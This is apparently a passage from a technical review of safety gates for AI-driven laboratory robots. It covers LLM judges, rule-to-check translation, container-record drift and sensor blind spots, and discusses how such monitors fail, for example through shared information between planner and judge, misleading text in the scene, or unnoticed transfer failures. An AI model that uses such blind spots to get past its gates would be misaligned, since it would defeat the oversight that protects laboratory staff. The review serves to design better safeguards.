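The planner and the judge can also rely on the same information. In LEASH, they use the same safety policy, so both may miss a hazard that the policy omits. They also use the same cameras, but the planner also receives depth measurements that the gates don't, so the judge may be less able to tell whether a tube is inside a slot or above it.

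Suh and colleagues had a language model write a comment for each step explaining why the plan needed it, so that the verifier wouldn't block sensible steps such as closing a program. But a good explanation can also make a bad step look sensible. They withheld the plan's intentions from the models that review each step after it has run, reasoning that an observer who knows the software meant to save a file can no longer distinguish a real save from an intended one.

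A judge needs the proposed action as input, but it doesn't need the planner's reasons. It should have at least one source of evidence that the planner lacks, such as a second camera or a sensor in the slot. To measure how independent the judge is from the planner, a laboratory can collect the planner's unsafe proposals and count how many the judge approves.

### Should an AI model be the gate?

The best argument for an AI judge is that some dangers are too varied to list. A coded rule can keep the arm 50 centimetres from a hand, but a list of rules would have to be very long to cover every object that shouldn't get wet, every pair of chemicals that shouldn't mix and every label that changes what a container is for. SafeGate and LEASH both caught hazards like these.

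Shared errors are one reason not to rely on such a judge, and updates are another. A new version can change the error rates even if the code and the threshold stay the same. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Jev with OpenAI's Decisions API, the share of unsafe instructions that the task gate stopped fell from about 52% to 20%. A laboratory that uses a hosted model should therefore fix the version if the provider allows it, and repeat its tests whenever the version changes. Text in the scene, such as a note or a label, can also mislead a judge.

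The rates of rare errors are also unknown. LEASH's 276 simulated runs without harm would put the rate of harm below about 1.1% if they were independent. But they were three repeats of 92 tasks, many of them variations on one another, so the real bound is higher. At 100 loads a day, a rate of 1.1% would mean about one harmful load a day.

These weaknesses matter much less if the judge can only block. The lid switch, the rotor sensor and the light curtain would still have to permit the load, and the judge could block it for a reason nobody had coded, such as a crack in the tube. A wrong approval would leave the laboratory no worse off than without the judge, and a wrong rejection would waste a technician's time. This holds only if nobody removes a sensor because the judge seems to cover it. *STAGE* (2026), which checks whether a robot's actions match its instructions, warns of the same false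 confidence, because an agent can pass such a check and still act unsafely if it has misperceived the scene.

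## What do the gates of laboratory robots check, and what do they miss?

Several research groups published gates for laboratory robots in 2026. These gates get their truth values from direct measurements, such as a weight, from devices' status messages, or from a record that the software updates whenever it sends a command. Records matter more here than in the centrifuge example because many laboratory preconditions concern what a container holds, and a camera can't tell hydrochloric acid from water.

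### From a written rule to a check

Laboratories write their safety rules for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, describe a system that turns such rules into checks that a robot's controller can run. One of their examples is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the rule applies to hydrochloric acid. A language model translates the rule into six fields:

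| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler then builds the check. It uses the type of constraint to select one of several prewritten functions, the list of actions to determine when that function runs, and the other fields as its settings. If the controller proposes pouring acid into a beaker, the function looks up the beaker's contents in the system's record, then checks whether a table of incompatible pairs lists the two substances. The language model plays no part at this stage, so a chemist can review the translation before the robot uses it.

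The table follows the closed-world assumption, since a pair that nobody entered counts as compatible. LabGuard also rejects or flags translations that it can't compile. That is better than running a faulty check, but the rule isn't enforced until someone repairs the translation.

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them to make 812 examples. They tested translators on rules from a source left out of training, and ran the resulting checks in a simulated laboratory.

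| Translator | Predicates matched exactly | Episodes with an unsafe event | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Pattern matching | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 19.6% | 28.7% | 7.5% |
| Full LabGuard | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

Every row includes checks, so the drop from 39.5% to 23.8% shows the benefit of a better translator rather than of having a gate. Even with the better translator, almost a quarter of episodes were unsafe. The true share may be higher, because the safety layer itself logged unsafe events in these runs and may have missed hazards that none of its checks covered.

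In a separate test that replayed 100 scripted scenarios, LabGuard caught 41 of the 70 unsafe ones. Checks built from the annotators' own translations caught 54, so imperfect translation accounts for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. Catching the other 16 would have required types of check that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction.

### Predicates that don't match the rule

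Grounding can therefore fail in a second way. Even when the evaluator's output e(z) matches the predicate's true value τ(s), the predicate may not express the condition the rule's writer meant to check. Perfect sensors don't fix this error, because they accurately measure the wrong condition.

The acid and bleach predicate checks only the destination. Suppose the arm has just dispensed bleach and uses the same pipette tip to draw acid for an empty beaker. The predicate allows the transfer because the beaker is empty, but the tip carries traces of bleach into the acid bottle. Listing only "pour" in another field of the translation would be a smaller mistake but could do more damage, because the check would then never run when the arm used a pipette.

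Some mismatches are harmless. Yang and colleagues point out that scoring by matching words can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. The prewritten functions also compensate for badly worded predicates if the translator picks the right constraint type and actions. The translator was better at picking actions, with an F1 score of 0.79.

A gate can also use rules written in plain language. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) give a language model 22 such rules and have it check a pipetting robot's program for violations before the run. One rule requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. They tested five models on 24 programs, 13 of which had a planted error. Every model found all 13. Each model wrongly flagged one to three of the 11 correct programs when given the rules, and three to eight without them. Pattern matching alone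 missed five errors, mostly because finding them required following the program's logic through loops and functions.

Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test gives little evidence about mistakes that no rule covers. Even a flawless program can fail when the robot runs it, for example if a pipette tip falls off.

### How a container record drifts

LabGuard keeps a record of each container's substance, volume, temperature and capacity. When it allows an action, it updates the record as if the action had succeeded, which is another case of carrying a truth value forward without measurement. This is optimistic even in simulation, where the arm completed only 57% of its basic pouring tasks with LabGuard running.

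Suppose beaker A holds 5 millilitres of bleach. The plan is to empty it into a waste bottle and then put acid in the beaker, but the pipette tip is blocked and no sensor detects this.

| Step | Record | Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A: bleach. Waste bottle: empty | A: bleach. Waste bottle: empty |
| Arm tries to move the bleach | A: empty. Waste bottle: bleach | A: bleach. Waste bottle: empty |
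| Planner proposes pouring acid into A | A is empty, so the gate allows it | Acid meets bleach and releases chlorine |

The gate approves the mixture that the rule forbids, even though the translation and the table of incompatible pairs are both correct. It would also block the acid from going into the waste bottle, where it would be harmless. A balance under beaker A would have exposed the failure, because the beaker would have weighed the same before and after the transfer.

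If 1% of transfers fail unnoticed and independently, the chance that at least one of 50 recorded transfers never happened is about 40%. Such errors in the record could also unbalance the centrifuge. If the record lists two tubes as equally full but one is nearly empty, the arm can place them opposite each other even when all four of its preconditions are true.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chose which samples to run on a real laboratory's mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies compounds by the mass of their ions. Before each run, the software checked that the sample existed by looking for its entry in the database. Wells B2 and C4 had entries, so the software allowed the injections, but neither well gave usable data. People had filtered the samples into the plate by hand, and the agent flagged both wells as possible failed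 transfers. The mistake wasted only instrument time, but the check would also have passed if the missing sample had mattered for safety.

The record can also be wrong from the start. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists plates in the wrong slot, the wrong rack of tips and missing reservoirs among common setup errors, and notes that a correct setup depends on the user confirming it.

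A more detailed model doesn't remove the problem. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, which checks container volumes and chemical compatibility in a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory, before a run. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) notes that such checks are only as valid as the geometry and device states in the twin. Status messages don't always correct those states, because some devices in the same work failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell success from failure.

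### Checks on software state

Some preconditions concern only the software, such as the length of a queue in memory. A gate can check these almost perfectly because it reads the value directly, without a sensor.

Liu and colleagues' agent made 465 tool calls during its main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Calls |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
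| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

These refusals prevented wasted runs and conflicts over the instrument, and one stopped the agent from acting before it had permission. None depended on what was in a well. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical, because they don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

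A software limit is only as firm as the controls on who can change it. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised its limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The gate then enforced the new limit as strictly as the old one.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines software and physical checks in a gate with three layers, and a command must pass all three. An interface layer checks that the command is well formed. A procedure layer checks that it fits the progress of the experiment. For example, this layer blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. The last layer checks whether the action is physically feasible, which requires information from the bench.

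### Checks on physical state

LabEvolver gets that information from a depth camera, a balance and a pH meter. The camera locates the objects at the start, and the other two instruments update the recorded mass and acidity of the solution after each action, so a failed pour would show up as missing weight. However, the balance can't identify the liquid, and the pH meter can distinguish acid from water but not one acid from another.

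Wang and colleagues ran the system on a real robot arm that had to bring a solution to pH 5. Across three AI models, the gate blocked 18 proposals when the planner had no memory of earlier trials and 2 when it did. The planner probably made better proposals with memory, but the number of blocks can't show how many bad proposals the gate missed.

AEGIS also monitors the bench. Its robot, the Opentrons OT-2, has no built-in way to sense whether it has drawn up or dispensed any liquid, so Setty and colleagues added a webcam that captures the pipette tip at four moments in each transfer. A statistical model trained on normal transfers flags unusual ones, and a vision-language model decides whether to pause the robot. They deliberately caused failures on a real robot, with five runs for each kind of failure. The system assumes the first six wells are normal and uses them for calibration. The last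 column gives the results when the vision-language model checked every well after those six.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught, flagged wells only | Caught, every well checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

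Water in a clear tip is nearly invisible from the side, and hydrochloric acid would be no easier to see. The result in the last row has a different cause. After dispensing, a tip that never held any liquid looks the same as one that emptied normally, so the vision-language model tended to pass it. The picture taken between the two containers does show the difference, and the statistical model sometimes detected it.

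When AEGIS caught a failure, the robot stopped about 13 seconds later, at the next break between steps. If a program uses one tip for several wells, the next well may be contaminated by then. Hamilton and Tecan sell liquid handlers that measure pressure during pipetting, which shouldn't depend on the liquid's colour, but these machines cost $100,000 to $300,000.

### A stronger test for an open door

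In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write programs for a real robot arm, including one that opened an incubator door. Early attempts failed because the gripper could close without holding anything, so the agent added a check of the measured gap between the jaws. The gap was about 0.5% of its full width when the jaws closed on nothing and 30% to 40% when they held the handle. The arm then tested the grip with a 5-millimetre pull.

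The agent had also been using shadows to judge the door's angle, and these proved unreliable. It switched to depth measurements, and to decide whether the door was open, it compared them with stored views of the door open and closed:

relative error = mismatch with the open view / difference between the open and closed views

A door that matches the open view exactly scores 0, and one that matches the closed view scores about 1. In the recorded run, the score fell from 1.417 to 0.179. The score is a much better basis for a predicate such as lid_open than a command to open the door. But the evidence comes from one laboratory, where the robot opened the door and then repeated the task in the same setting. In the second laboratory, the agent stopped before touching the door because it couldn't align the gripper reliably.

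WetRobo uses these tests to judge whether a task succeeded, not to permit the next action. The same agent wrote the program and its success test, so a laboratory should have someone else examine the test before using it in a gate.

### Crashes and missing measurements

A stored record that was correct when the software wrote it can be wrong after a crash. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) connects an AI agent to RoboChem-Flex, a robot that runs chemical reactions in a flowing stream. If the control software crashes during a campaign, its stored state still lists the campaign as running. When the software restarts, it detects that this can't be true, puts the robot into an error state, marks the unfinished runs as failed, and waits for a technician to set up the robot again.

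The software needs the technician because it can detect that its own process died but can't determine what is now in each vial. Before any chemistry starts, the technician must certify the layout of the vials. The software then checks the layout for impossible positions, excess volumes and two vials in one place, but it wouldn't detect that the technician had swapped two vials of the same size.

If the software can't determine whether an experiment is still running, it reports "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone, because destroying a running experiment is worse than finding out late that one has stopped. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to abandon work, but not for deciding whether to start a dangerous action.

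The agent handled missing data less well on a second platform, which measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The agent's first program recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, which counts as a very poor result. Two of the failures happened because a lamp had shifted slightly and the camera software couldn't trace the droplet. The false values steered the search away from promising mixtures until the agent reviewed the results and proposed recording such failures as missing.

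### Where the truth values come from

| System | Direct measurement | Status messages | Stored record | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabGuard | Arm position | None | Container contents | Simulation |
| LabEvolver | Camera, balance, pH meter | Gripper and motors | Progress of the task | Physical laboratory |
| AEGIS | Camera on the pipette tip | Completed commands | The robot's program | Program files and a physical robot |
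| Mass spectrometer agent | None before injection | Instrument and queue | Registered samples, injection limit | Physical laboratory |
| WetRobo | Jaw gap, camera depth | None | Views of the open and closed door | Physical laboratories |
| La Agente Óptima, flow chemistry | None of the vial contents | Robot status and limits | Vial layout certified by a technician | Physical laboratory |

The best figures on missed hazards come from simulation or from failures that the researchers planted. In their physical trials, Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mainly count refusals, which the software logs automatically. Wrong approvals can be counted only if something else reveals the mistake, because the log records them the same way as correct ones.

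The two empty-looking wells are the closest these trials come to field data on wrong approvals. The software approved injections from 28 wells, and two of them (7%) apparently held no usable sample. With so few wells, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, and the estimate comes from a single plate prepared by hand. The researchers detected the failures only because they had added the same reference compound to every well before the transfer, and its signal was missing from B2 and C4.
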